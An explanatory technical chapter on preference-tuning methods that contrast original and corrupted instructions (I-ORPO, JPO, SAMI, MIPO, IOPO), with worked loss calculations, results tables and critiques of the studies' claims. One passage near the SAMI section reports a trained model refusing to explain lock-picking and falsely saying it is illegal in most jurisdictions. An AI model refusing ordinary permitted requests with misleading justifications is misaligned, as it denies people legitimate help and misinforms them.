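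## Instructional ORPO: the corrupted instruction in place of the rejected response

Instructional ORPO (I-ORPO) trains a model to give a response a higher probability under the original instruction than under a corrupted one, so each example needs only one response. Pham and colleagues developed it for *Suri*, their dataset of texts several thousand words long. After SFT on these texts, models often wrote incoherently and missed the constraints towards the end of an instruction. Preference tuning might have helped, but preference pairs are hard to get for texts this long.

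### Judging long texts

A person comparing two long stories has to keep both in mind, check them against every constraint, and weigh coherence and detail. Pham and colleagues paid annotators $16 an hour to check texts of about 4,000 words against roughly ten constraints each, which took 20 to 25 minutes per text. At that rate, checking two responses for each of Suri's 10,000 training instructions would take more than 6,600 hours and cost over $100,000.

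The labels would also be noisy. The team measured annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.0 and 0.2 across all their tasks.

Language models are much cheaper judges. The team gave three of them a constraint and a text, and asked whether the text satisfied the constraint fully, partly or not at all. They then compared the answers with the majority view of human annotators on 30 texts:

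| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the human majority | 39% | 24% | 13% |
| Disagreement between "fully" and "partly" | 22% | 63% | 1% |
| Disagreement between "partly" and "not at all" | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Disagreement between "fully" and "not at all" | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| No answer | – | – | 39% |

Pham and colleagues concluded that these judges were unreliable. This is hard to dispute for Gemini, but the case against Claude and GPT-4o is weaker. Most of Claude's disagreements with the human majority were over whether a text satisfied a constraint fully or only partly. If those two answers counted as one, Claude would match the majority 87% of the time and GPT-4o would match it 61% of the time. The human majority was also a poor standard for these texts, because an alpha of 0.0 means it was largely a matter of chance and no judge could reliably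 match it.

Newer models still have trouble judging long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with human experts on 1,966 texts, such as research reports, surveys and stories, averaging about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and setup, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, where guessing between two texts gives 50%. The best combination, which used reference material, reached 67%. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 but no Claude or Gemini model, so stronger judges may exist.

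On creative writing, average accuracy was 58%. Swapping the order of the two texts also changed some judges' choices, in 46% of the creative-writing pairs for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy on creative writing did not fall as the texts got longer, so length was not the main problem. The pairs came from the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tests subjective preferences. The 14 language models in that study averaged only 53.9%.

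Results on other stories are mixed. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of stories from Reddit and found that the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time. Reward models trained on about 44,000 such pairs reached 78%. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), however, a language model's scores differed significantly from human scores on all 11 aspects of creativity.

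Language models do much better on narrow questions. In *LongRecall* (2025), they only had to compare single facts from long answers with facts from a reference. Their agreement with the human majority (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.72 and 0.87, close to the 0.83 and 0.85 among the human annotators. The judges of the Suri texts also considered one constraint at a time, but had to search the whole text. Splitting the text into pieces might make it easier to check whether a story includes a particular event. It would not help much with tone or coherence, so the problem that led to I-ORPO is smaller now but remains.

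### Human texts and inferred instructions

To build an SFT dataset, a person or a model usually writes responses to existing instructions. Pham and colleagues instead used instruction backtranslation. They collected texts people had already written and had GPT-4 Turbo infer an instruction for each one.

The 20,000 texts come in nearly equal numbers from three collections: fan fiction from Archive of Our Own, published books from Books3, and web documents such as blog posts and obituaries from RedPajama. The team cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words, so some stories stop before the end. They used 10,000 texts for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

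Each inferred instruction has a main goal, which summarises the text, and about ten constraints. The constraints can concern content, such as "describe a supportive mother and absent father", or style, such as using short, choppy sentences. GPT-4 Turbo had to list them in the order of the original text and avoid direct quotations. More than half of the constraints concern only content, and 56% apply to large parts of the text rather than to a single place. Producing the instructions cost about $2,000.

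Backtranslation provides long, human-written responses without paying anyone to write them, but the instructions are only guesses. Annotators found that the texts fully satisfied about 87% of their constraints and partly satisfied the rest. Agreement between annotators was low (alpha was only 0.1), but nearly all disagreements were between full and partial satisfaction, and none were between full satisfaction and none. Most of the inferred instructions are therefore probably close enough to train on.

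GPT-4 Turbo then corrupted the instructions by editing every constraint as little as possible and leaving the main goal unchanged. In one example from its prompt, a demand for cliffhangers at the end of each chapter becomes a ban on them, and in another, first person becomes third person, as in the lighthouse example. The prompt required the new constraints to be consistent with one another and with the main goal, but incompatible with the originals. The consistency matters because a model could easily recognise a corrupted instruction that contradicted itself. The only reported check on the corruptions is one researcher's review of 50 of them.

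Every training example has an original instruction x_w, a corrupted instruction x_l and a single response y. In the running example these are x1, x2 and y1, so I-ORPO compares the two entries in the left-hand column of the table.

### The I-ORPO loss

The loss is the ORPO loss with one change. In the odds ratio, the odds of the same response under the corrupted instruction replace the odds of the rejected response:

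I-ORPO loss = −log p(y | x_w) − λ × log σ( log( odds(y | x_w) / odds(y | x_l) ) )

Pham and colleagues write the odds with a plain P(y | x) and do not specify an average over tokens. The example below uses per-token averages, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) does for ORPO.

As before, the first-person story y1 has an average log-probability of −1.00 under x1 and odds of 0.582. Under x2, its average is −1.05, p is 0.350 and the odds are 0.538. The odds ratio is 1.081 and its logarithm is 0.078. Since σ(0.078) is 0.519, the penalty is 0.655. With the team's λ of 0.4, the full loss is 1.000 + 0.262 = 1.262.

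The next table compares three possible results of training:

| | y1 under x1 | y1 under x2 | SFT term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.00 | −1.05 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 1.262 |
| Rises equally under both | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.900 | 0.653 | 1.161 |
| Rises only under x1 | −0.90 | −1.05 | 0.900 | 0.580 | 1.132 |
| Falls under both, but the gap widens | −1.04 | −1.20 | 1.040 | 0.581 | 1.273 |

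Plain SFT would give the second and third rows the same loss, because its loss does not include x2. I-ORPO gives the third row a lower loss, though only by 0.029. In the last row the story becomes less probable even under the correct instruction, much as in likelihood displacement. The SFT term gives some protection against this, because it makes the loss in that row higher than before training.

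The gradient of the penalty has the same form as in ORPO, with the two instructions in place of the two responses. The penalty pushes y1's average log-probability up under x1 with weight 0.76 and down under x2 with weight 0.74. Multiplying by λ reduces both weights to about 0.30, compared with 1 for the SFT term. Because both pushes act on the same text, they nearly cancel for a change that makes y1 more probable under any instruction, and such a change barely lowers the penalty. The penalty mainly affects how much the story's probability depends on the instruction. The model also cannot lower the penalty by favouring longer or more polished text, since there is no second text to compare.

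The derivation in the paper's appendix omits the same minus sign as the original ORPO derivation, and the omission again should not have affected training. The accompanying explanation is also wrong here, because it says that the first term lowers the response's probability under the correct instruction and the second raises it under the corrupted one.

Averaging over tokens has a larger practical effect, because Suri's responses are about 4,400 tokens long. Suppose that a constraint affects only 100 tokens of a 4,000-token story, and that the correct instruction raises the log-probability of each of them by 1. The whole story is then e^100 times as probable under the correct instruction, but its average log-probability per token is only 0.025 higher. If the average under the correct instruction is −1.00, the penalty is 0.674, barely below the 0.693 for a model that ignores the constraint.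 The example's weight, 1/(1 + OR), is still 0.49, so the example would affect training almost as strongly as at the start, however well the model had learned the constraint.

### How the model was trained

Pham and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. They made two passes over the data with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−5. They tried other learning rates and LoRA settings without getting better texts, but report no tests of other values of λ.

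The team kept only one constraint in each instruction during I-ORPO training, to reduce noise and make the original and corrupted versions easier to tell apart. The two instructions in an example therefore had the same main goal and differed in a single constraint. They also trained a comparison model with SFT on the original instructions, using the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of passes, but those instructions contained varying numbers of constraints.

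The team chose two passes by reading 30 texts from each stage of training. More passes produced longer texts but also more repetition.

I-ORPO worked only with LoRA. When the team trained all of the model's parameters, they saw no sign that it was learning. According to a training log from the project, the log odds ratio in one of these runs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6, rose after about a third of the first pass, as it should. But the probabilities the model gave to the instructions also drifted apart, and the texts it wrote after one pass were poor.

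The penalty is not meant to change the probability of an instruction, so the drift may mean that the model was learning the surface cues discussed earlier, although the log does not establish the cause. With LoRA, the instructions' probabilities stayed stable, and the response's probabilities under the two instructions diverged after about half a pass. LoRA may have helped by limiting how much the model could change.

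### Length, repetition and ranking accuracy

Both fine-tuned models learned to write long texts. When asked for 5,000 tokens, the original Mistral model wrote about 1,100 on average, the SFT model about 4,800 and the I-ORPO model about 5,100. Most of this improvement must come from the human-written texts, since SFT achieved nearly all of it without corrupted instructions.

Long texts often become repetitive, so the team counted how many of the models' texts contained the same sequence of five tokens at least three times. This was true of 24% of the I-ORPO model's texts, 29% of the SFT model's and 12% of the original model's. The original model's texts were less than a quarter as long, which left far less room for repetition. In both fine-tuned models, repetition did not become more frequent after the first 2,048 tokens.

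The clearest difference between I-ORPO and SFT is in ranking accuracy. Here this means the share of test examples in which the human-written text has a higher total log-probability under the original instruction than under the corrupted one. The team varied how many constraints the instructions included and how many of those were corrupted. They also trained another SFT model with one constraint per instruction, as in I-ORPO:

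| Constraints included | Constraints corrupted | Original Mistral | SFT | SFT, one constraint | I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 90.6% | 99.8% | 99% | 100.0% |
| All | Half | 92.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 100.0% |
| All | One | 90.4% | 91.0% | 65% | 98.3% |
| Half | All of those included | 79.7% | 97.8% | 96% | 99.9% |
| One | One | 62.5% | 81.2% | 76% | 98.4% |

Pham and colleagues report that I-ORPO improved on the original model by at least 10% in every setting. But in the first three rows of their results, the gain is only 9.4, 7.9 and 7.9 percentage points, and in two of those rows it is below 10% even relative to the original score. The paper's introduction makes the same claim for both fine-tuned models, but SFT gained only 0.6 points when one constraint out of the full list was corrupted.

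The I-ORPO model detected a single changed constraint in over 98% of cases, whether the instruction contained one constraint or all of them. The one-constraint SFT model was trained on instructions of the same kind, yet it scored 76% with one constraint and only 65% when one constraint in a full list was corrupted. On the full list it did much worse than the original model. I-ORPO's advantage in ranking accuracy therefore does not come from the different number of constraints in training.

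However, I-ORPO trains for something very close to ranking accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo corrupted the test instructions with the same prompt as the training instructions. The I-ORPO model may therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's edits. The SFT models cannot have learned this because they never saw a corrupted instruction, but they could still benefit if the original instructions share more words with the texts than the corrupted ones do. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that both fine-tuned models may have had an advantage on Suri's test set, and they did not measure ranking accuracy on other data.

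A high ranking accuracy also does not require a large difference per token. If the log-probability of each token in a 4,400-token text is higher by 0.001, the difference adds up to 4.4, which makes the whole text about 80 times as probable. Such a small change per token might have no visible effect on what the model writes.

The team also asked the models directly which of two instructions had produced a text. Every model, including the I-ORPO model, always chose the first instruction. I-ORPO had changed the probabilities the model gives to texts, but the model could not use this change to answer the question.

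I-ORPO training did little harm to other skills. The I-ORPO model scored 62.8% on MMLU, compared with 58.7% for the original model and 57.8% for the SFT model. The I-ORPO model's mathematics score on GSM8K hardly changed from the original, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 83.7% to 80.3%.

### What readers thought

If the I-ORPO model is so much better at recognising when a text violates a constraint, it might also be expected to violate fewer constraints when it writes. The human evaluation found almost no improvement. Annotators checked 30 texts from each model against a total of 321 constraints:

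| | SFT | I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 67% | 68% |
| Partly satisfied | 17% | 16% |
| Not satisfied | 16% | 16% |

A difference of one percentage point is about three constraints, which is much too small to be meaningful when the annotators agreed so little. The evaluation did not include the original Mistral model, so the results also do not show that either kind of training improved constraint-following. For two constraints, the paper prints passages from all three models and describes every passage as a decent attempt.

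Annotators did prefer the I-ORPO model's texts to the SFT model's. They compared the texts with a particular constraint in mind and chose the I-ORPO text 72% of the time for how coherently it worked in the constraint, 73% for its level of detail and 67% for readability and enjoyment. They complained that the SFT texts repeated ideas, had confusing plots and lacked proper endings. The I-ORPO texts read more naturally but were sometimes too wordy.

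The preference on enjoyment could be due to chance, because with 30 pairs, a result of 67% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Pham and colleagues calculated that about 23 pairs would be enough to detect the effect, but they estimated the effect's size from the same results, so the calculation adds no independent support.

The annotators' agreement was also close to chance, with an alpha of 0.0 for coherence and detail and 0.1 for enjoyment. Annotators can still share an overall preference without agreeing on which texts are better. If two annotators each chose the I-ORPO text 72% of the time, but independently of each other, they would agree on about 60% of the pairs. That is the agreement expected by chance, so alpha would be about zero.

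The annotators compared I-ORPO only with the SFT model trained on varying numbers of constraints, so the different number of constraints in training may have affected the result. It probably did not favour I-ORPO, because the one-constraint SFT model wrote shorter texts (about 4,000 tokens) and repeated itself more often. The team also read 30 of its texts and found more gibberish and fewer satisfied constraints. But they knew which model had written the texts, so a blind comparison would be more convincing.

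It is unclear why training on corrupted instructions would lead to better endings. The team suggest that the SFT model left stories unfinished because some of the training texts were cut short. The I-ORPO model learned from the same shortened texts and still wrote coherent endings, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Training it to connect the text more closely with the instruction may have helped it stay on track over thousands of words, but the team do not test this.

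### The missing comparisons

The experiments compare I-ORPO only with SFT. They do not test corrupted instructions against rejected responses, although a developer would have to choose between the two. Pham and colleagues call DPO infeasible for Suri because human preference judgements on long texts are so expensive. But a model could have written rejected responses to the corrupted instructions, as in the methods described earlier. The team already had an SFT model that could write texts of the right length, and they used it to generate 5,000 texts for the test set. They could have afforded to generate another 10,000 for training.

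In such a comparison, if the chosen responses were human-written and the rejected ones came from the SFT model, training could teach the model to imitate human prose without paying more attention to the constraints. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran into a similar problem when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama the rejected ones. A fairer test would have the SFT model answer both the original and the corrupted instruction, then train on the two answers with ORPO. I-ORPO avoids this problem because it pairs the same response with both instructions, but without a direct comparison nobody knows how much this helps.

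The choice of corrupted instruction also needs testing, since the team did not try unrelated instructions, instructions with a constraint left out, or paraphrases that keep the meaning. If paraphrases worked nearly as well as contradictions, the benefit would have to come from something other than learning the constraints. Training with several constraints per instruction would show whether the restriction to one is necessary, and varying λ would show how much the penalty contributes.

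All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one language. Pham and colleagues released their code, both trained models and most of the data. They withheld the Books3 texts, about a third of the total, for copyright reasons, so only researchers with their own copy of Books3 can rebuild the full dataset. Independent tests of I-ORPO are hard to find. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a later method, input-output preference optimisation (IOPO), that compares instructions as I-ORPO does but also compares responses.

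## What comparing instructions can and cannot teach

I-ORPO compares the odds of one response under two instructions. DPO could make a similar comparison, with the corrupted instruction in place of the rejected response, but its derivation would no longer hold, because the partition function Z(x) depends on the instruction and cancels only when both sides of the comparison share the same one. With either loss, the comparison measures how strongly a response depends on its instruction, which is only part of what makes a response good.

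### The term that does not cancel

Rafailov and colleagues wrote the reward of a response as β times a log ratio plus β × log Z(x). For one response y under an original instruction x_w and a corrupted instruction x_l, the difference in reward is therefore

r(x_w, y) − r(x_l, y) = β × log( π*(y | x_w) / π_ref(y | x_w) ) − β × log( π*(y | x_l) / π_ref(y | x_l) ) + β × [ log Z(x_w) − log Z(x_l) ]

A DPO loss that compares two instructions would use the first two terms and omit the last, which nobody can compute. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that methods that train on single responses have to learn log Z(x) explicitly.

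Omitting the term can reverse the training signal. Suppose that only two responses exist, a and b, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that β is 1:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of a | 2 | 1 |
| Reward of b | 3 | 0 |
| log Z | 2.62 | 0.62 |
| Optimal probability of a | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Implicit reward of a | −0.62 | 0.38 |

Response a has a higher reward under x1 than under x2, but the optimal model produces it less often under x1 because b is an even better response there. The implicit reward of a is 1 lower under x1 than under x2. Adding the 2 from the log Z row gives the true difference, +1. A DPO loss with x1 as the correct instruction for a would push the probability of a under x1 above its probability under x2, the reverse of their order in the optimal model.

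Corrupted instructions usually avoid this reversal. If y is better than the reference model's usual response under x_w and worse than usual under x_l, its implicit reward is positive under x_w and negative under x_l, so the rewards are in the right order whatever the values of Z. Response a fails this condition because it is worse than usual under x1. A good story that satisfies the original instruction and violates the corrupted one normally meets the condition.

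The size of the difference can still be wrong. In the earlier example of easy and hard instructions, log Z differed by up to 1.93, almost as much as the gap of 2 between a good response and a bad one.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, acknowledged the problem and tried to limit it. Their method compares the chosen response to one prompt with rejected responses to other prompts in the same batch. They argue that similar prompts should have similar values of Z, so they drop the term and give more weight to comparisons between similar prompts. They measure similarity by comparing vectors that represent the prompts' meanings.

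This assumption suits paraphrases better than corrupted instructions. Adding "without using the letter e" to the lighthouse instruction barely changes the text but makes good responses far rarer. Changing "first-person" to "third-person" is safer, because a model probably follows either demand about equally often. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) raised the same objection to DPO losses that compare images.

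### What I-ORPO gives up

I-ORPO has no missing term because its loss, like ORPO's, is not derived from a reward. For the same reason, it lacks DPO's guarantee that a perfect solution maximises the RLHF objective.

I-ORPO avoids the formal problem, but it still needs a good response to train on, which Suri's human-written texts usually provide. If a developer trained it on response a, with x1 as the original instruction and x2 as the corrupted one, both parts of the loss would raise the probability of a under x1, although b is the better response. SFT on a would also raise that probability.

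### Joint preferences over instructions and responses

A developer can also keep DPO's derivation by treating the instruction and the response as a single text. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, proposed joint preference optimisation (JPO), which uses comparisons such as whether one summary suits its article better than another summary suits a different article. The loss is the DPO loss with the joint probability P(x, y) in place of P(y | x). Each log ratio then has two parts:

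log( π_θ(x, y) / π_ref(x, y) ) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + log( π_θ(x) / π_ref(x) )

All instruction-response pairs now belong to one distribution with one partition function, which cancels in every comparison. At the optimum, the second part of the log ratio equals log Z(x) plus a constant, so it supplies the term that DPO would omit. If the reference model assigns equal probability to x1 and x2 in the example with responses a and b, the optimal joint model makes x1 about 7.4 times as probable as x2. The pair (x1, a) has a probability of 0.24 and (x2, a) has 0.09, a ratio of e, which matches the true reward difference of 1.

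The model also learns which instructions are probable, which is useless in a chatbot, where the user supplies the instruction. With corrupted instructions as the negative examples, the model could reduce the loss by making edited instructions less probable, without learning anything about the response. In the Suri project's failed run without LoRA, the probabilities of the original and corrupted instructions diverged.

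Bansal and colleagues first checked whether people and ChatGPT could compare responses to different instructions. They used responses that had already won or lost against another response to the same instruction. When both responses in a new pair had won or both had lost, the annotators still chose a winner 71% of the time. For instance, people preferred a suggestion to bathe a dog with itchy skin to a muddled refusal to provide a chilli recipe, although both had lost their original comparisons.

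When one response had won and the other had lost, the annotators preferred the earlier winner only about half the time. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called the rest a tie. So a response can win under its own instruction and still compare badly with a response to another instruction, much as b beats a under x1 while a beats b under x2. Agreement between people was also lower on these comparisons, falling from 69% to 62% on summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% on dialogue.

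The team then trained Mistral 7B on ChatGPT's labels and had ChatGPT compare the models' responses with the datasets' reference responses:

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO used both ordinary and joint comparisons, so it had about twice as much preference data as DPO. With the same amount of data as DPO, it still scored 71.9% on summaries, and it scored 71.7% with joint comparisons alone. KTO, which has no term for the probability of the instruction, came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries, so that term may not explain JPO's improvement over DPO.

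In a further test on AlpacaEval 2, JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points without any new labels. The training pairs combined chosen responses from UltraFeedback with rejected responses to different instructions, on the assumption that the chosen ones were better. None of these experiments isolates the effect of changing the instruction, because the response changed along with it.

Some comparisons make little sense to an annotator. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a reply to a request for a fried-rice recipe with a reply to a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. The first reply should be helpful and the second should refuse, so annotators may favour whichever quality they value more. The team suggest comparing only similar instructions. Corrupted instructions meet this condition because they are made by altering the original.

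### Pointwise mutual information

An instruction contrast has a clear meaning even without a reward. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable a response is under one instruction than on average over all instructions:

PMI(x; y) = log( P(y | x) / P(y) )

P(y) is the same whichever instruction the model receives, so it cancels when one PMI is subtracted from another for the same response:

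PMI(x_w; y) − PMI(x_l; y) = log P(y | x_w) − log P(y | x_l)

The right-hand side is the instruction contrast. Suppose x1 and x2 are the only instructions and are equally common. The first-person story y1 then has a PMI of 0.69 with x1 and −4.31 with x2. The difference is 5, the same as the gap in the left-hand column of the original table.

The average PMI between instructions and the responses a model writes to them is their mutual information. A model with high mutual information can still be useless. For example, it could answer "1" to every request for a first-person story and "3" to every request for a third-person one. Neither answer is a story, but each identifies the instruction perfectly, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible value for two equally common instructions. If a quality such as fluency makes a response more probable by the same factor under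 every instruction, it cancels out when instructions are compared.

Truth is slightly different, because an answer's truth often depends on the question. A model that gives Rome as the capital of France and Paris as the capital of Italy also has the maximum mutual information for those two questions. Training on "Paris" with the question about France as the original and the one about Italy as the corrupted version would help correct the error, but only because someone supplied the right answer. The contrast strengthens the connection between instruction and response, but the data determine whether that connection is correct. In I-ORPO, people wrote the responses and the SFT term trains the model to imitate them, so the model does not have to learn fluency from the contrast.

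*InfoPO* (2025) relates ordinary DPO to a different kind of mutual information, between a response and its preference label for a given prompt. Those labels contain a judgement of quality, which is missing from the connection between an instruction and a response.

A model may also learn to recognise the better response without learning to write better ones. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that accurately predicting preferences is not enough to show that a model's responses have improved, partly because of likelihood displacement. Similarly, in the Suri results, I-ORPO achieved nearly perfect ranking accuracy but satisfied hardly more constraints than SFT.

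### Training a model to increase mutual information

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAMI, a method that uses mutual information as the training objective and needs neither preference labels nor example responses. One language model writes principles, such as being harmless, and their opposites, which are combined into short lists called constitutions. The model being trained then answers the same question under two different constitutions. Training makes each response more probable with its own constitution and less probable with the other.

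If the two lighthouse instructions stood for the constitutions, SAMI would compare the four entries of the original table along both rows and down both columns. With two constitutions, maximising its objective is equivalent to minimising

SAMI loss = −¼ × [ log σ(gap in row 1) + log σ(gap in row 2) + log σ(gap in column 1) + log σ(gap in column 2) ]

The gaps are 10, 10, 5 and 15. The largest of the four loss terms, −log σ(5), is 0.007, so training with SAMI on these two stories would change the model little. Unlike DPO's loss, SAMI's has no reference model or β.

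Fränken and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each starting again from the original model but using responses from the latest version. GPT-4 then judged which of two responses fitted the desired principles better, using 250 prompts for each comparison. The table gives the trained models' win rates after the third round, with a correction for length in the dialogue tests:

| Task | Author of the principles | Model trained | Against its original version | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
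|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Claude Opus | Mistral 7B | 66% | 54% |
| Harmless dialogue | Claude Opus | Mistral 7B | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries | Claude Opus | Mistral 7B | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Claude Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 68% |

The improvements over the original models are large enough to be convincing. The comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct is less convincing, because with 250 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 54% win rate could easily be chance. The larger Mixtral model was also already slightly better than Mistral 7B Instruct at summaries before training.

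The team also trained Llama 3 70B to write summaries according to 15 principles, such as talking like a pirate. The trained model beat the original 60% of the time on these principles and 63% of the time on five it had not seen in training. This suggests that it learned something about following principles in general.

Win rates for adherence to a constitution are little evidence of whether a model's responses are true. In one example, the trained Mistral model declined to explain how to pick a lock, recommended a locksmith, and said that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions. This is misleading because people may generally pick their own locks, but the false claim still makes the response easier to recognise as an attempt to be harmless.

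SAMI needed a separate safeguard for fluency because the model produced gibberish when trained for too long. The team stopped training early, after only six updates in the third round of the dialogue and first summary experiments. They also tried a KL penalty, but it did not help in initial tests. SAMI also favoured longer responses, unless the principles asked for concise ones. I-ORPO's SFT term offers more protection against gibberish because it keeps training the model on complete human-written texts.

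*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared SAMI with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers first tried to have the base model write its own training data, then used its stronger Instruct version instead. In 57.5% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged SAMI's responses more faithful to the principles than DPO's. Both methods beat SFT, SAMI with a win rate of 58.2% and DPO with 56.5%.

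### Mutual information from ordinary preference pairs

DPO can increase the mutual information between prompt and response without comparing instructions in its loss. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* introduces a newer method, mutual information preference optimisation (MIPO), that does this. A model writes the chosen response to the correct prompt and the rejected response to a random, unrelated prompt. DPO then trains on both as responses to the correct prompt.

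The connection with mutual information follows from the way the pairs are made. Suppose an observer sees two responses, knows that the model wrote one to x_w and the other to x_l, and has to guess which is which. The log-odds that y1 is the response to x_w and y2 the response to x_l are

[ log P(y1 | x_w) − log P(y1 | x_l) ] − [ log P(y2 | x_w) − log P(y2 | x_l) ]

These are two instruction contrasts, one subtracted from the other. In the lighthouse example they are 5 and −15, which gives log-odds of 20. With enough data of this kind, the reward margin of DPO's ideal solution equals these log-odds. When the second prompt is random, the average P(y) replaces P(y | x_l), and each contrast becomes the PMI of a response with the correct prompt.

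The same reasoning applies to any method that generates a rejected response from a corrupted instruction. Although the corrupted instruction does not appear in the DPO loss, training on the pairs still makes the model favour responses that it would write to the original instruction but not to the corrupted one. If no judge filters the pairs, they contain no other information about quality.

MIPO's reported gains are mostly between 3% and 16% for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, though the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is 51%. So unrelated prompts can be useful for some purposes, even though they are poor negative examples for teaching a single constraint.

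### Comparing two instructions and two responses

Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) solves the problem of Z(x) by using all four combinations of two instructions and two responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, developed it for instructions with many constraints. They put the two matching combinations, x1 with y1 and x2 with y2, in one group and the two mismatched combinations in the other. The Bradley-Terry model then compares the total rewards of the groups:

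P(matching group wins) = σ( r(x1, y1) + r(x2, y2) − r(x1, y2) − r(x2, y1) )

Each group contains x1 once and x2 once, so β × log Z(x1) and β × log Z(x2) both cancel. Write L(x, y) for the log ratio log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The loss is

IOPO loss = −log σ( β × [ L(x1, y1) + L(x2, y2) − L(x1, y2) − L(x2, y1) ] )

Suppose training has changed the four log-probabilities of the lighthouse stories by these amounts:

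| | y1 (first-person story) | y2 (third-person story) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (asks for first person) | +2 | −4 |
| x2 (asks for third person) | −4 | +1 |

With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 4 + 4) = 1.1, and the loss is 0.287. The margin equals the sum of two DPO margins, one for each row: 0.6 under x1 and 0.5 under x2. It also equals the sum of two instruction margins, one for each column: 0.6 for y1 and 0.5 for y2. Both sums contain the same four terms, grouped differently, so IOPO can learn nothing from the columns that it couldn't learn from the two rows together.

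IOPO's loss also stays the same when a response's probability changes by the same factor under both instructions. If training doubled the probability of y1 under both x1 and x2, the margin would stay at 1.1, so the model cannot reduce the loss by favouring first-person stories in general. But the loss also cannot teach the model that one story is better written than the other, or stop both stories from becoming less probable under both instructions.

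Training on the two rows as separate DPO pairs pushes all four probabilities in the same directions as IOPO, but with different strengths. DPO would give the two pairs weights of 0.35 and 0.38, while IOPO gives all four entries a weight of 0.25, based on their combined margin. One row can therefore compensate for the other: row margins of 2.0 and −0.9 would give the same IOPO loss of 0.287, even though the second pair is in the wrong order.

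### IOPO's results

Zhang and colleagues created TRACE, a set of 119,345 training instructions and 1,042 test instructions with up to 15 constraints each. They had Qwen2 72B add, remove or revise constraints in x1 to make x2, which y1 was meant to violate. The same model then wrote y2, kept it only if it satisfied every constraint in x2, and checked that the four combinations of instruction and response made sense.

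The team trained two chat models and tested them on TRACE and three existing sets of instructions. The scores below are for TRACE instructions with several constraints, the strict version of IFEval, the share of CFBench instructions satisfied in full, and the share of individual requirements satisfied on ComplexBench:

| Model and method | TRACE | IFEval | CFBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
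| Qwen2 7B, before training | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 56.1 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 62.9 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOPO | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 | 71.8 |

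IOPO beat DPO on these and the study's other eight scores. Most of the differences are 1 to 3 points, but those on IFEval are 4.5 to 7.2. SFT and DPO both lowered Llama's strict IFEval score, while IOPO raised it. Programs check the responses on IFEval, so the biases of a language model judge cannot explain this result.

The comparison between DPO and IOPO changes the data as well as the loss. Qwen2 72B wrote a deliberately worse response to the original instruction for DPO, and a good response to an altered instruction for IOPO. Earlier experiments with judges had suggested that answers to altered instructions make better negative examples than deliberately bad answers. IOPO also processes more tokens per example.

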